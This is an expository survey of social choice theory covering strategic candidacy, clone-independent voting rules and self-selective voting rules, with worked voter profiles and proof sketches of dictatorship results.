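Candidates can also change the list of options themselves, by entering or leaving a race. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary for governor of Oregon in 1934 and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, while Zimmerman received 95,519 and the Republican nominee, Joe Dunne, received 86,923. If either Zimmerman or Dunne had withdrawn, the other might have won.

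Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, studied such decisions as a game in which candidates first decide whether to run, and a voting rule then selects a winner from those who do. The rule is candidate-stable if, when everyone runs, no losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing. This is independence of losing options, limited to the removal of one loser from the full list. They proved that, with three or more potential candidates, any unanimous and candidate-stable rule is dictatorial, meaning that a single voter's favourite wins whenever all the candidates run or all but one do.

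A 1998 draft of the article outlines the proof. When all voters rank the same three candidates on top and the rest of each ranking is fixed, the two conditions force the rule to choose as if it had a collective ranking, and Arrow's theorem then yields a dictator. Repeated use of candidate stability shows that the same voter is the dictator for every set of three, and then for all other profiles.

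The draft also gives an example with three voters, who rank the candidates a b c, b c a and c a b. The group votes on a against b, and then on the winner against c. Voters who look ahead know that c would beat a but lose to b, so the first vote is in effect between b and c, and b wins. If c withdraws, a beats b. A candidate c who shares the third voter's ranking prefers a to b, and so has reason to withdraw.

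Such decisions can also harm the voters. In another example from the draft, the voters rank c d a b, d a b c and b c d a. Suppose the group votes on c against a, then the winner against b, then the winner of that against d. If d stays out, voters who look ahead elect a, although all three prefer d to a. If d runs, they elect c. So if d prefers a to c, d will stay out, and the voters will elect an option that isn't Pareto optimal.

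The theorem allows candidates any preferences, including a preference for a rival over themselves. It also holds under the seemingly more realistic assumption that every candidate likes their own victory best, provided the candidates are not voters. It even holds if stability requires only that no candidate would gain by withdrawing when all the others run. A losing candidate can still have any preferences among the rivals, so if their withdrawal would change the winner from x to y, they may prefer y and gain by withdrawing. Eraslan and McLennan, in *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, extended the framework to rules that can return several winners and to voters who rank candidates as equal.

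### Preferences that follow the clone sets

Berker and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming that each candidate wants the winner to be as close to itself as possible, and so likes its own victory best. They define the distance between two candidates as the size of the smallest clone set that contains both, minus one, counting the full list of candidates as a clone set. In the 12-voter profile, a1 is at distance 1 from a2 and distance 3 from b and c.

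Under any rule that is independent of clones and returns one winner, running is then a dominant strategy, meaning that a candidate never does worse by running, whatever the others do. To see why, suppose y wins when a candidate withdraws. If the candidate runs instead, independence of clones implies that the winner belongs to the smallest clone set containing both the candidate and y, and no member of that set is further from the candidate than y. Under plurality, however, a2 has reason to withdraw from the 12-voter election, because a1 then wins instead of b.

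Candidates may not believe this, however. In the few United States elections that use single transferable vote, the major parties still hold primaries to choose one nominee, even though doing so does not improve the party's chances under that rule. Berker and colleagues suggest that candidates may withdraw because they fear that they will harm their party or that voters will blame them for a defeat.

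They therefore set a stricter condition, using a concept Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. A strategy is obviously dominant if, judged from the moment the player has to choose, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. A player can recognise such a strategy without working out the outcome of each combination of other players' choices.

Running is not obviously dominant under single transferable vote. In the 12-voter profile, the worst outcome for a1 if it runs is that b withdraws and c wins. The best outcome if a1 withdraws is that a2 wins, which a1 prefers to c winning. These two outcomes depend on different choices by b. Once b's choice is fixed, a1 never does better by withdrawing, but seeing this takes some reasoning.

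Under the repaired rule, the organisers can work down the tree, asking each candidate whether they are running only on reaching the branching point directly above that candidate. In the example, they ask b and c first, and ask a1 and a2 only if A wins against those who run. If a1 runs, either a1 or a2 will win. If a1 withdraws, the best possible outcome for a1 is that a2 wins. Running is therefore now obviously dominant for a1. Berker and colleagues prove that this holds for every candidate and for the repaired version of any neutral rule. A composition-consistent rule needs no repair, so carrying it out this way doesn't change its results.

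The order of the questions matters as much as the rule. If all candidates had to declare at the start, a1 could fear that b would withdraw and c would win, even under the repaired rule. In practice, a party could appear on the ballot under its own name and hold its primary after winning. The procedure also helps candidates who understand the rule but distrust the people running the election. The organisers can promise each candidate that someone from their smallest clone set will win if they run, and the candidate can check the promise against the result.

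All of this, including the escape from the 2001 theorem, depends on the strong assumption that candidates don't care which member of a rival clone set wins. In an earlier example, four voters rank x y z, three rank z y x and two rank y x z. Single transferable vote elects x, but if z withdraws, y wins by five votes to four. The three voters who like z best all prefer y to x, and a candidate who shared their view would withdraw. The model excludes this because x and y form a clone set. They are therefore equally distant from z, so z must be indifferent between them.

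The distance may also misrepresent real sympathies. Berker and colleagues point out that if every voter ranks two extremists from opposite ends of the political spectrum at the bottom, the two form a clone set. The model then treats each as the other's closest ally.

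## 2000: a rule that must choose itself, and why only dictatorship does

Resistance to cloning concerns whether a rule gives consistent results when the list of options changes. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) introduced self-selectivity, which is consistency between a group's choice of an option and its choice of a voting rule.

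### Turning rankings of options into rankings of rules

Koray derives each voter's ranking of the rules from their ranking of the options, so a voter ranks one rule above another if they prefer the option the first rule picks at the given profile. All the rules on the list must be neutral, so that each can choose among rules as it does among options.

Voters who care only about the result are indifferent between two rules that pick the same option, but a voting rule needs rankings without ties. Koray therefore considers every way of breaking the ties, including those in which different voters break the same tie differently, and calls each resulting set of strict rankings a dual profile. A rule is self-selective at the original profile if it picks itself on at least one dual profile. It is universally self-selective if this holds at every profile and against every finite list of neutral rivals.

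Şenocak (2009), in *Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions*, adapts an example of Koray's with four voters and three options.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |
| 4 | a | b | c |

The list contains plurality, the Borda count and a Condorcet rule. Plurality picks a, which has two first places. The Borda count also picks a, with five points to b's four and c's three. In the pairwise contests, a beats c, and b ties with both a and c. Since neither a nor b loses a contest, Şenocak's Condorcet rule uses voter 1's preference to choose between them and picks b.

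Voters 1 and 3 prefer b to a and so rank the Condorcet rule first, while voters 2 and 4 rank it last. All four are indifferent between plurality and the Borda count. Each can break this tie in two ways, which gives 2⁴ = 16 dual profiles. If they all put the Borda count above plurality, then under Borda scoring the Borda count gets six points, the Condorcet rule four and plurality two. If they all do the opposite, plurality gets six points and the Borda count two. The Borda count still passes, because one favourable dual profile is enough.

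If a rule had to pick itself on every dual profile, no rule could pass. When all voters agree on the best option and every rule on the list picks it, the voters are indifferent between the rules. Any set of rankings of the rules is then a dual profile, including one in which every voter puts the same rival first, and a unanimous rule would pick that rival. Koray and Slinko point out that only a constant rule could pick itself on all these profiles, and a neutral rule cannot be constant. The weaker requirement lets every tie be broken in the rule's favour, so a rule that still fails does not fail because of how ties were broken.

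### When every rule picks itself

In the 19-voter profile, the Borda count picks a, a Condorcet rule picks b, the runoff picks c and plurality picks d. These choices all differ, so there is only one dual profile, which Koray and Slinko write out.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Borda | Runoff | Condorcet | Plurality |
| 4 | Condorcet | Borda | Runoff | Plurality |
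| 5 | Runoff | Borda | Condorcet | Plurality |
| 6 | Plurality | Condorcet | Borda | Runoff |

Each of the four rules picks itself from this table, so all four pass.

But this is not evidence for any of them. The table is the original profile with each option's name replaced by the name of the rule that picks it. A neutral rule's choice doesn't depend on what the options are called, so the Borda count, which picked a, must now pick whatever replaced a, which is the Borda count. If a list contains exactly one rule for each option, every neutral rule on it automatically chooses itself.

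The result can change when no rule on the list picks a particular option. If the group drops the runoff, no remaining rule picks c, and the Borda count then picks the Condorcet rule, just as b overtook a when c was off the original ballot. If the list contains only plurality and the runoff, 13 of the 19 voters prefer the runoff, so plurality picks it.

### Plurality against Borda

Countries that vote on their electoral system usually choose between the existing rule and one alternative, as Switzerland did in 1918, New Zealand in 1993 and the United Kingdom in 2011. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera and Kerman, 2025) studies self-selection in such two-way contests. It begins with two examples in which five voters choose between plurality and the Borda count.

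In the first example, three voters rank the options x y z w and two rank them y z w x. Plurality picks x by three first places to two. The Borda count picks y, with 12 points to x's nine. The first three voters therefore prefer plurality and the other two prefer the Borda count. When the Borda count is used to choose between these two rules, each first place earns one point, so it picks plurality by three points to two.

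The second example has the opposite result.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | w | z |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | w | z | x |
| 4 | z | y | w | x |
| 5 | w | y | z | x |

Plurality picks x, the only option with two first places. The Borda count picks y, which has 11 points, compared with seven for w and six each for x and z. Voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer y to x, so three of the five voters prefer the Borda count to plurality. When plurality is used to choose between the two rules, it therefore picks the Borda count.

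With two rules on the list, plurality and the Borda count both reduce to majority voting, so both choose the rule whose winner a majority prefers. That rule is plurality in the first example and the Borda count in the second, so neither chooses itself at every profile.

### The theorem and its proof

Koray proved that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. A dictatorial rule is self-selective because it picks the dictator's favourite option, so no rival rule can pick anything the dictator likes better. The dictator therefore ranks the rule first, or level with others that pick the same option. With any such tie broken in its favour, the rule tops the dictator's ranking and so picks itself.

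Unanimity rules out one other kind of self-selective rule, the "anti-dictatorship", which always picks whatever one particular voter ranks last. At any profile, no rival rule can pick an alternative this voter likes less, so some dual profile has the anti-dictatorship at the bottom of the voter's ranking of rules, and it picks itself. Koray and Slinko show that, with at least three voters, dictatorships and anti-dictatorships are the only neutral rules that are universally self-selective.

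Showing that no other unanimous rule passes is harder. Koray proved it using Arrow's theorem, since a universally self-selective rule generates collective rankings that satisfy Arrow's conditions. Koray and Slinko later gave a direct proof. The outline below uses its main ideas, with some shortcuts that unanimity allows.

The proof starts by deriving independence of losing options. Suppose the rule picks a at some profile, and some of the losers are then removed. For each loser that stays, the proof adds to the list one neutral rival that picks that loser at the original profile. Such a rival always exists. If voter 1 ranks the option third, for example, it can be the rule that picks voter 1's third choice, or their last choice when there are fewer than three options. The list now has exactly one rule for each option that stays, so its only dual profile is the original profile with the other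 losers deleted and the remaining options renamed. A self-selective rule must pick itself there, so by neutrality it must still pick a after those losers are removed.

Independence makes the rule's choices between pairs of options transitive. Suppose that, for given ballots, the rule picks x when only x and y are left, and y when only y and z are left. It cannot pick z from all three, because z would then still win after x was removed. It cannot pick y either, because y would then still win after z was removed. So it picks x, and x still wins when only x and z are left. The pairwise choices therefore rank all the options, with the rule's winner at the top.

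Suppose everyone in a group of voters prefers x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the rule picks x from the two. By neutrality, the group also gets its choice from any other pair that splits the electorate the same way. We call such a group decisive. By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive. Whenever the electorate divides into two groups, one of them is decisive, because the rule must pick one of the two options.

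Take a decisive group that has at least two members but is not the whole electorate, and split it into two parts. Give the voters these rankings.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the decisive group | a | b | c |
| The other part | b | c | a |
| Everybody else | c | a | b |

The decisive group prefers b to c and everybody else prefers c to b, so the rule picks b over c. If it also picks b over a, the second part has prevailed against all other voters, so that part is decisive. If it picks a over b, then by transitivity it also picks a over c. Only the first part prefers a to c, so the first part is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the argument reduces it to one voter.

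This voter prevails when everyone else disagrees with them, but a dictator must prevail however the others vote. Suppose the voter ranks x first, z second and y third, and all the others rank z first, with x and y below it in either order. The rule picks x over z, because the decisive voter prefers x and everyone else prefers z. It picks z over y by unanimity. It therefore picks x over y by transitivity, however the others rank those two. The decisive voter's favourite therefore beats every other option, and the voter is a dictator.

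### Ten voters in a cycle

A majority cycle shows how an ordinary rule fails. Suppose four voters rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A, and three rank C > A > B. Seven of the ten prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A.

| The rule picks | A rival picks | Voters who prefer the rival |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 6 |
| B | A | 7 |
| C | B | 7 |

If the group settles two-way contests by majority, it will replace whatever rule it has with one of these rivals. Each row involves only two rules that pick different options, so there are no ties to break and only one dual profile. The new rule can be replaced in the same way. A rule that picks C replaces one that picks A, but loses to a rule that picks B, which loses to a rule that picks A.

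A rival rule can be a familiar one, such as single transferable vote. Plurality, the Borda count and Ranked Pairs all pick A here. Under single transferable vote, B and C tie for the fewest first places. If the tie-break eliminates B, its three ballots go to C, which beats A by six to four. The Borda count would therefore pick this version of single transferable vote over itself. Dictatorship avoids the cycle only because it ignores the majority. If one of the four voters who rank A first is the dictator, the six who would prefer a rival can't change the result.

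This kind of failure requires a cycle. When there is a Condorcet winner, a Condorcet rule picks it, and no majority prefers any option that a rival rule could pick to it.

### The connection with honest voting

The theorem resembles Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result on strategy-proof rules, which also leaves only dictatorship. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Koray proved that, for neutral and unanimous rules, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to strategy-proofness together with independence of losing options. The equivalence also holds if strategy-proofness is replaced by monotonicity or by always picking a Pareto optimal option.

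The proof for each of these pairs relies mostly on independence. For example, suppose a unanimous rule that satisfies independence picks x although every voter prefers y. If every option except x and y is removed, independence requires the rule to still pick x, but unanimity requires it to pick y. The rule must therefore always pick a Pareto optimal option. The rest of the proof above then shows that it is a dictatorship, which is both strategy-proof and monotonic.

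A rule must work for any number of options, so it can be strategy-proof and still fail to choose itself. Suppose voter 1 is the dictator when there are three options and voter 2 is the dictator otherwise. Nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking, since the number of options determines who decides and the dictator always gets their first choice. Now suppose the group has four options, and voter 2's favourite is voter 1's last choice. If the group must choose between this rule and two others that pick different options, voter 1 decides because there are three rules, and ranks this one last, so the rule doesn't choose itself. Self-selectivity requires the same voter to be the dictator for every number of options, which the theorem on honest voting does not require.

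### Fewer rivals, or one at a time

One way to weaken the test is to allow fewer rivals. Koray and Unel (2003), in *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain*, allowed only rules that depend solely on each voter's first choice. This excludes the Borda count but allows plurality, if its tie-break also uses only first choices. They found that a neutral and unanimous rule of this kind passes against the others only if it is a dictatorship. Unel had already reached this conclusion in a master's thesis, *Explorations of self-selective social choice functions* (1999), which also found non-dictatorial rules that pass when only certain profiles can occur.

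The cycle in the proof partly explains why this restriction does not help. A dictatorship depends only on one voter's first choice, and each of a, b and c is somebody's first choice, so three dictatorships can represent them on the list. Koray and Slinko give a small example in which the Borda count fails to choose itself. If two voters rank a b c d e and one ranks e b c d a, the Borda count picks b with nine points to a's eight. The dictatorship of the first voter picks a, which two of the three voters prefer to b, so the Borda count picks the dictatorship over itself.

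We can also test a rule against one rival at a time, as in a referendum. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman proved that a neutral rule that picks itself against every single rival also picks itself against every finite list of rivals, so dictatorship is again the only neutral and unanimous rule that passes.

Their proof also begins with independence of losing options. Suppose a rule F picks x. For any loser y, some neutral rival picks y, and F must pick itself from this pair. By neutrality, F then picks x when only x and y are on the ballot. Now suppose that F picks another option, w, after some losers are removed. By the same reasoning, applied to the shorter ballot, F picks w when only x and w are left. But we already know that F picks x from those two, so it must keep picking x when losers are removed.

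Suppose next that F faces a longer list and picks a rival G on some dual profile. By independence, F still picks G when the list contains only F and G. If F and G had picked different options at the original profile, F would have failed against a single rival, contrary to assumption. So they picked the same option, and all voters are indifferent between them. Swapping F and G on every ballot therefore gives another dual profile, and by neutrality F picks itself on it.

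The equivalence requires a rule to pass against every possible rival. But on a particular list, a rule can pass against several rivals together and fail against one of them alone. In Şenocak's four-voter example, the Borda count passes against plurality and the Condorcet rule together. Without plurality, the voters split two to two between the Borda count and the Condorcet rule. Voter 3 breaks ties in this version of the Borda count and prefers the Condorcet rule, so the Borda count fails.

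Earlier work at Bilkent University had found partial versions of the equivalence. Altuntaş (2011), in *Measuring Self-Selectivity via Generalized Condorcet Rules*, reported that testing rivals separately gives the same result as testing them together when they all come from one family of Condorcet-type rules. *Explorations on X-self selectivity* (2017) found that, for rules satisfying independence, a test against a small set of rivals can sometimes determine the result for a larger set.

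### Should absurd rivals count?

Koray and Slinko object that universal self-selectivity makes a rule compete with "most ridiculous rules" that no society would consider using. One example is the proof's rule of always picking voter 1's third choice, which can select an option even when every voter prefers another one. A group could reasonably exclude such a rule before voting, and it might also exclude dictatorships as illegitimate.

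The objection affects some parts of the argument less than others. The five-voter examples need only plurality and the Borda count, and the ten-voter example works with single transferable vote as the rival, so a group that considered only familiar rules would still find that they sometimes fail to choose themselves. The step that reduces the deciding group to one voter also doesn't need a rival rule that picks a bad option, because each of the three options in the cycle is some voter's first choice.

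The last step of the proof does need such a rival. In that step, every voter prefers z to y. To conclude that the rule picks x over y, the proof removes z, and the list must then contain a rival that picks y. If the group bars rules that pick options that are not Pareto optimal, there is no such rival and the step fails. The proof then no longer shows that the one remaining decisive voter is a dictator, so other self-selective rules may exist.

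Barring rival rules creates a further problem, because the group needs a procedure for deciding which ones to bar. Koray and Slinko reply that societies already have norms about which rules are acceptable, and that they would find it hard to argue against a society that excluded inefficient ones. They also judge the unrestricted test too strong to be useful. It does not help a group choose between plurality, the Borda count and Ranked Pairs, because all three fail, while dictatorship passes. The test is also useless when there are no rivals, since, as Altuntaş notes, any rule passes if it is the only one on the list.

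## 2008: self-selection among admissible rules, and its link to cloning

When voters rank voting rules by the options the rules pick, each ballot is the voter's original ballot with two changes. Options that no rule on the list picks are removed, and an option that several rules pick appears once for each of those rules. Voters are indifferent between rules that pick the same option, so its copies are adjacent on every ballot. These copies form a clone set in Tideman's sense, unless every rule on the list picks that option. Breaking the ties between these rules is equivalent to ordering the clones.

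### Padding the list of rules

Plurality picks d in the 19-voter profile, and every Condorcet rule picks b. If the list contains only plurality and one Condorcet rule, options a and c drop out because neither rule picks them. The 13 voters who rank d last prefer the Condorcet rule, so plurality selects that rule over itself by 13 votes to six.

The result can change if the list contains more Condorcet rules. Ranked Pairs, Schulze's method and minimax all pick b here, since they differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. The 13 voters are therefore indifferent between these rules and may split their first-place votes among them.

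| Rules on the list | First places for plurality | Most even split of the other 13 | Can plurality pick itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, one Condorcet rule | 6 | 13 | No |
| Plurality, two Condorcet rules | 6 | 7, 6 | No |
| Plurality, three Condorcet rules | 6 | 5, 4, 4 | Yes |

A rule needs only one favourable way of breaking the ties to pass, so plurality passes against three Condorcet rules together, although it fails against any one of them alone.

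The Borda count can benefit from copies of its own choice. It picks a, but ten of the 19 voters prefer b, so it rejects itself when the only alternative is a Condorcet rule that picks b. Suppose the dictatorship of a voter who ranks a first is added, and everyone places it directly below the Borda count. With two, one and zero points, the Borda count scores 9×2 + 10×1 = 28, the Condorcet rule 20 and the dictatorship nine, so the Borda count picks itself. The same effect explains Şenocak's four-voter example, where the Borda count passed only while plurality, which picked the same option, was also on the list.

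Whoever draws up the list of rules can therefore exploit clones just as someone who controls the list of options can. Koray and Slinko forbid entering the same rule twice, but this gives little protection, because one can always write a new rule that agrees with an existing one at a given profile and differs elsewhere.

Universal self-selectivity removes the problem by testing a rule against every list. Plurality fails against a single Condorcet rule, so it fails the test even if it passes on other, padded lists. The test is severe because any combination of withdrawals and copies that leaves the winner on the ballot corresponds to some list of neutral rules. A universally self-selective rule must withstand every such combination.

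### Constitutions

The proof that only dictatorships pass relied on rival rules that may pick an option even when every voter prefers another. Koray and Slinko (2001), in *On consistent social choice functions*, had already tried testing a rule against a limited class of rivals. Their 2008 article defines the class by means of a constitution, which specifies the options that a rule may choose at each profile. A rule is admissible if it always picks a permitted option. Three constitutions serve as their main examples:

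- Everything is permitted.
- Only Pareto optimal options are permitted.
- Only options that at least one voter ranks first are permitted.

A constitution must be neutral, hereditary and tops-inclusive. Neutral means that it treats options alike whatever their names. Hereditary means that if only permitted options are left on the ballot, all of them are still permitted. Tops-inclusive means that it permits every voter's first choice and, if it ever permits an option that is not Pareto optimal, every voter's second choice at all profiles.

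Koray and Slinko defend the requirement about first choices as respect for individual preferences. They justify the requirement about second choices, which looks technical, on grounds of fairness. An option that isn't Pareto optimal is nobody's first choice. If the constitution permits such an option and some voter ranks it second, for example, other voters whose second choices were not permitted could complain.

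These conditions exclude some constitutions that a group might want. One example is a constitution that permits only options with an above-average Borda score. In the 19-voter profile the average is 28.5, so a and b qualify with 36 and 33 points. When c and d are removed, a has nine points and b has ten, so a no longer qualifies and the constitution is not hereditary. A constitution that guarantees the election of the Condorcet winner is not tops-inclusive, because it would permit only b, although a, c and d are each the first choice of at least four voters. A group that regards majority rule as a basic norm therefore cannot include it in a constitution that meets these conditions.

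*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) uses "constitution" in another sense, to mean the rule for changing the voting rule. According to the paper, decisions about budgets, appointments and emergencies made under the ordinary voting rule can make this higher-level rule ineffective. Koray and Slinko's restriction faces the same danger, because it limits the choice of rules only if those who win ordinary votes respect it.

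### Cloning that includes withdrawal

Koray and Slinko define cloning more broadly than Tideman does. They let any number of copies, including zero, replace an option, so withdrawing an option counts as cloning it.

Their condition, called resistance to cloning of essential alternatives, applies to constitutions. To test a constitution, we start with a profile, remove every option the constitution does not permit and optionally some that it does, and then add copies of any that remain. The constitution is resistant if the voters can order the copies so that it permits all the remaining originals and none of the copies.

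The Pareto constitution passes because every voter can rank each original above its copies, so that the copies are not Pareto optimal. The same ranking works for the constitution that permits only first choices, since no copy comes first on any ballot.

The condition needs to hold for only one suitable order. If it had to hold for every order, the Pareto constitution would fail whenever two voters disagreed about how to rank an original and its copy, because both would be Pareto optimal. Tideman's axiom applies to every order of the clones, but it concerns only whether some member of the clone set wins.

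Koray and Slinko count the constitution that permits everything as resistant to cloning, but it does not meet their stated condition because it permits the copies as well as the originals. This does not affect their results, since dictatorships and anti-dictatorships pass the universal test anyway.

A 2006 working paper by Koray and Slinko also contains a corollary, omitted from the 2008 manuscript, that a clone-resistant rule with a single winner must be dictatorial or anti-dictatorial. This is false under the definition above. If we treat the rule's winner as the only permitted option, only the winner and its copies remain on the ballot. Any neutral rule then picks the original under some order of the copies, so every neutral rule is clone-resistant. The corollary becomes true if losers may also stay on the ballot, with or without copies, because clone resistance is then the same as universal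 self-selectivity.

### Why clone resistance lets a rule choose itself

Koray and Slinko's first theorem concerns constitutions that are neutral and resistant to cloning of essential alternatives. For each voter, it identifies two rules that pick themselves at every profile against every finite list of admissible rivals. One picks the voter's favourite permitted option, and the other, a constitutional anti-dictatorship, picks the permitted option the voter likes least.

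The proof for voter 1's anti-dictatorship has three steps:

1. Let x be the permitted option that voter 1 likes least at some profile. The anti-dictatorship picks x. Every admissible rival also picks a permitted option, so voter 1 likes no rival's choice less than x.
2. The ballot of rules is the original ballot with only permitted options left, some of them in several copies. Because the constitution is clone-resistant, voters can break the ties so that it permits exactly one rule from each group of rules that agree. Because the constitution is neutral, that rule can be the anti-dictatorship in the group that picks x.
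3. Voter 1 ranks this group at the bottom. The anti-dictatorship is therefore the permitted rule that voter 1 likes least, and it picks itself.

The same proof works for the rule that picks the voter's best permitted option, with the top of the ranking in place of the bottom. If the constitution permits all first choices, that rule is an ordinary dictatorship.

Koray and Slinko show with an example that the theorem needs some clone resistance. Suppose a constitution permits any option that at least one voter ranks first or second, and three voters have these rankings.

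| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | d | b |
| 2 | b | a | d | c |
| 3 | b | a | d | c |

Options a, b and c are permitted. Voter 2's constitutional anti-dictatorship picks c, the Borda count picks a, and plurality picks b. If these are the only rules available, voter 1 ranks the anti-dictatorship second, so it is permitted. Voter 2 ranks it last, so it picks itself.

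If we add voter 1's dictatorship, which picks a, as the Borda count does, voter 1 ranks both rules above the anti-dictatorship, which falls to third place. Voters 2 and 3 still rank it last. Each voter can break the tie between the Borda count and the dictatorship in two ways, which gives eight dual profiles. The anti-dictatorship is in no voter's top two in any of them. Adding this copy of a therefore means that the constitution no longer permits the anti-dictatorship, so it cannot pick itself.

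Similar failures occur if the constitution permits options that at least one voter ranks in their top k, where k is at least three, or options that no more than a fixed number of others beat in every voter's ranking. In the first case, a copy of a better option takes up a place in the voter's ranking. In the second, it adds to the number of better options. Koray and Slinko conclude that only dictatorships pass under these constitutions.

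### Only two kinds of rule remain

Their second theorem assumes at least three voters, a constitution that is neutral, hereditary and tops-inclusive, and a set of admissible rivals large enough that, at every profile, each permitted option is picked by at least one rival. Under these assumptions, any admissible rule that always picks itself against finite lists of these rivals must be either a dictatorship or a constitutional anti-dictatorship.

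The proof resembles the one for universal self-selectivity but uses a weaker form of independence, in which removing losing options leaves the winner unchanged as long as all the remaining options were permitted at the start. The step that splits a decisive group still works and again leads to a single voter who prevails when everyone else disagrees.

However, this voter need not be a dictator. Voter 1's Pareto anti-dictatorship picks the Pareto optimal option that voter 1 likes least, and it gives every other voter the same power. If x and y are the only options and only voter 2 prefers x to y, both are Pareto optimal, and the rule picks x because voter 1 likes it less. Koray and Slinko show that either every group that includes a certain voter is decisive, which makes that voter a dictator, or every group that excludes a certain voter is decisive, which makes that voter an anti-dictator.

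If the constitution permits only options that some voter ranks first, the individual voters' dictatorships are enough rival rules, since each permitted option is the choice of one of them. An anti-dictatorship, which picks the option that a particular voter likes least among all the voters' first choices, can also pass. Koray and Unel had excluded this rule from their test because it needs one voter's full ranking.

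The 2006 working paper extends the theorem to rules that are not neutral. The result of such a rule may depend on the order in which options appear on the ballot, so the rule must choose itself however the rules on the ballot are ordered. Only the same two kinds of rule pass this test.

### The Pareto anti-dictatorship in practice

Consider voter 1's Pareto anti-dictatorship at this profile.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
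|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d |
| 2 | b | a | d | c |
| 3 | c | a | b | d |

All three voters prefer a to d, so d is not Pareto optimal. The other options are each somebody's first choice. Voter 1 likes c least among them, and the rule picks c.

Suppose the voters compare the anti-dictatorship, which picks voter 1's last choice, with the Borda count, which picks a, and voter 2's dictatorship, which picks b. Voter 3 ranks the anti-dictatorship first, so it is Pareto optimal among the rules. Voter 1 ranks it last, so it picks itself.

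The Pareto anti-dictatorship would fail Koray and Slinko's test if the ordinary anti-dictatorship, which picks voter 1's last choice, d, were allowed to compete. If these are the only two rules available, voters 1 and 3 prefer the Pareto anti-dictatorship and voter 2 prefers the ordinary one, so both rules are Pareto optimal. Voter 1 likes the ordinary one less, so the Pareto anti-dictatorship picks it instead of itself. The Pareto anti-dictatorship passes the test only because the constitution bars rules that can pick an option like d.

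Koray and Slinko defend this rule by saying that its choice is always efficient, depends on everyone's opinion, and "does not give anybody an unfair advantage". If all voters are sincere, the choice is Pareto optimal, and the other voters' rankings help determine which options are available. Voter 1 also gains nothing from the special role. But the rule is not anonymous, because it picks b instead of c if voters 1 and 3 exchange ballots.

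It can also be very unfair to the majority. Here c wins although two of the three voters prefer both a and b to it. If x and y are the only options and 99 out of 100 voters, including voter 1, prefer x, y still wins because the remaining voter prefers it.

The claim about unfair advantage is even harder to defend if voter 1 votes insincerely. Suppose voter 1 submits b c d a. Option a is still Pareto optimal, since no other option ranks above it on both of the other ballots. The rule picks a, voter 1's real favourite, because it is now at the bottom of voter 1's ballot.

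This also works at other profiles. Voter 1 can obtain any option by ranking it last, unless there is another option that all the other voters prefer to it. This gives voter 1 nearly a dictator's power, but using it safely requires knowing the other voters' preferences. Koray and Slinko's framework already assumes that voters have this information.

Other voters can manipulate the rule too, and the result may be inefficient. If voters 1 and 3 are sincere and voter 2 submits d b a c, option d becomes Pareto optimal on the ballots and wins because voter 1 ranks it last. Voter 2 gains by lying because they prefer d to c, but all three voters prefer a to d.

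Because this rule is not a dictatorship, Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that it must sometimes reward dishonest voting. Koray had proved that neutral and unanimous rules guarantee honest voting if they are universally self-selective, but the group loses that guarantee when it restricts which rival rules are considered.

### Why independence of clones is not enough

A rule can satisfy Tideman's axiom and still not choose itself, even though a ballot of rules is full of clones. Ranked Pairs is one such rule. In the ten-voter cycle, it elects A because it skips C's victory over A, the narrowest of the three victories.

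| Options that the rules on the list pick | Option whose rules win under Ranked Pairs | Can Ranked Pairs pick itself? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | Yes |
| A and B | A | Yes |
| A and C | C | No |

Ranked Pairs, with a fixed voter to break ties, is independent of clones, so the number of rules that pick each option makes no difference. Padding the list helped plurality, but it can neither help nor harm Ranked Pairs. The result depends on whether any rule picks B. If none does, B drops out, and C's win over A decides the result.

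Tideman's axiom does not cover this withdrawal, because B has no clone in the original profile. Some voters rank A between C and B, and others rank C between B and A. Composition consistency does not help either, since this version of Ranked Pairs satisfies it. Both conditions address copies on a ballot of rules, but not all the options missing from it. Banning inefficient rules does not change the outcome, because the rival could be the dictatorship of a voter who ranks C first.

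The implication does hold in the other direction. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that a neutral rule that always picks itself satisfies independence of losing options, and that any neutral rule with this property is independent of clones. By independence of losing options, the winner stays the same if a losing clone drops out. Suppose instead that a winning clone x drops out and an outsider w then wins, although x's clone y is still on the ballot. By the same property, the rule picks x from x and w, but w from y and w. A neutral rule cannot do this, because each voter ranks x and y on the same side of w.

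| Rule | Independent of clones | Independent of losing options | Picks itself against all neutral rivals | Picks itself against all neutral rivals that always pick Pareto optimal options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto anti-dictatorship | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs, one fixed voter breaks ties | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plurality | No | No | No | No |

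The Pareto anti-dictatorship is independent of clones because voters who all prefer an outsider to one clone also prefer it to the other clones, and because voter 1 ranks the clones together. It is not independent of losing options. If a and b drop out of the three-voter profile above, d becomes Pareto optimal and replaces c as the winner.

### Koray and Slinko's question about Condorcet rules

At the end of their article, Koray and Slinko suggest that self-selectivity seems more compatible with Condorcet rules than with rules that award points, and ask whether any Condorcet rule is self-selective. Their second theorem rules out a self-selective Condorcet rule among constitutions that meet their conditions, provided the rivals cover all the permitted options, because a Condorcet rule with three or more voters is neither a dictatorship nor a constitutional anti-dictatorship.

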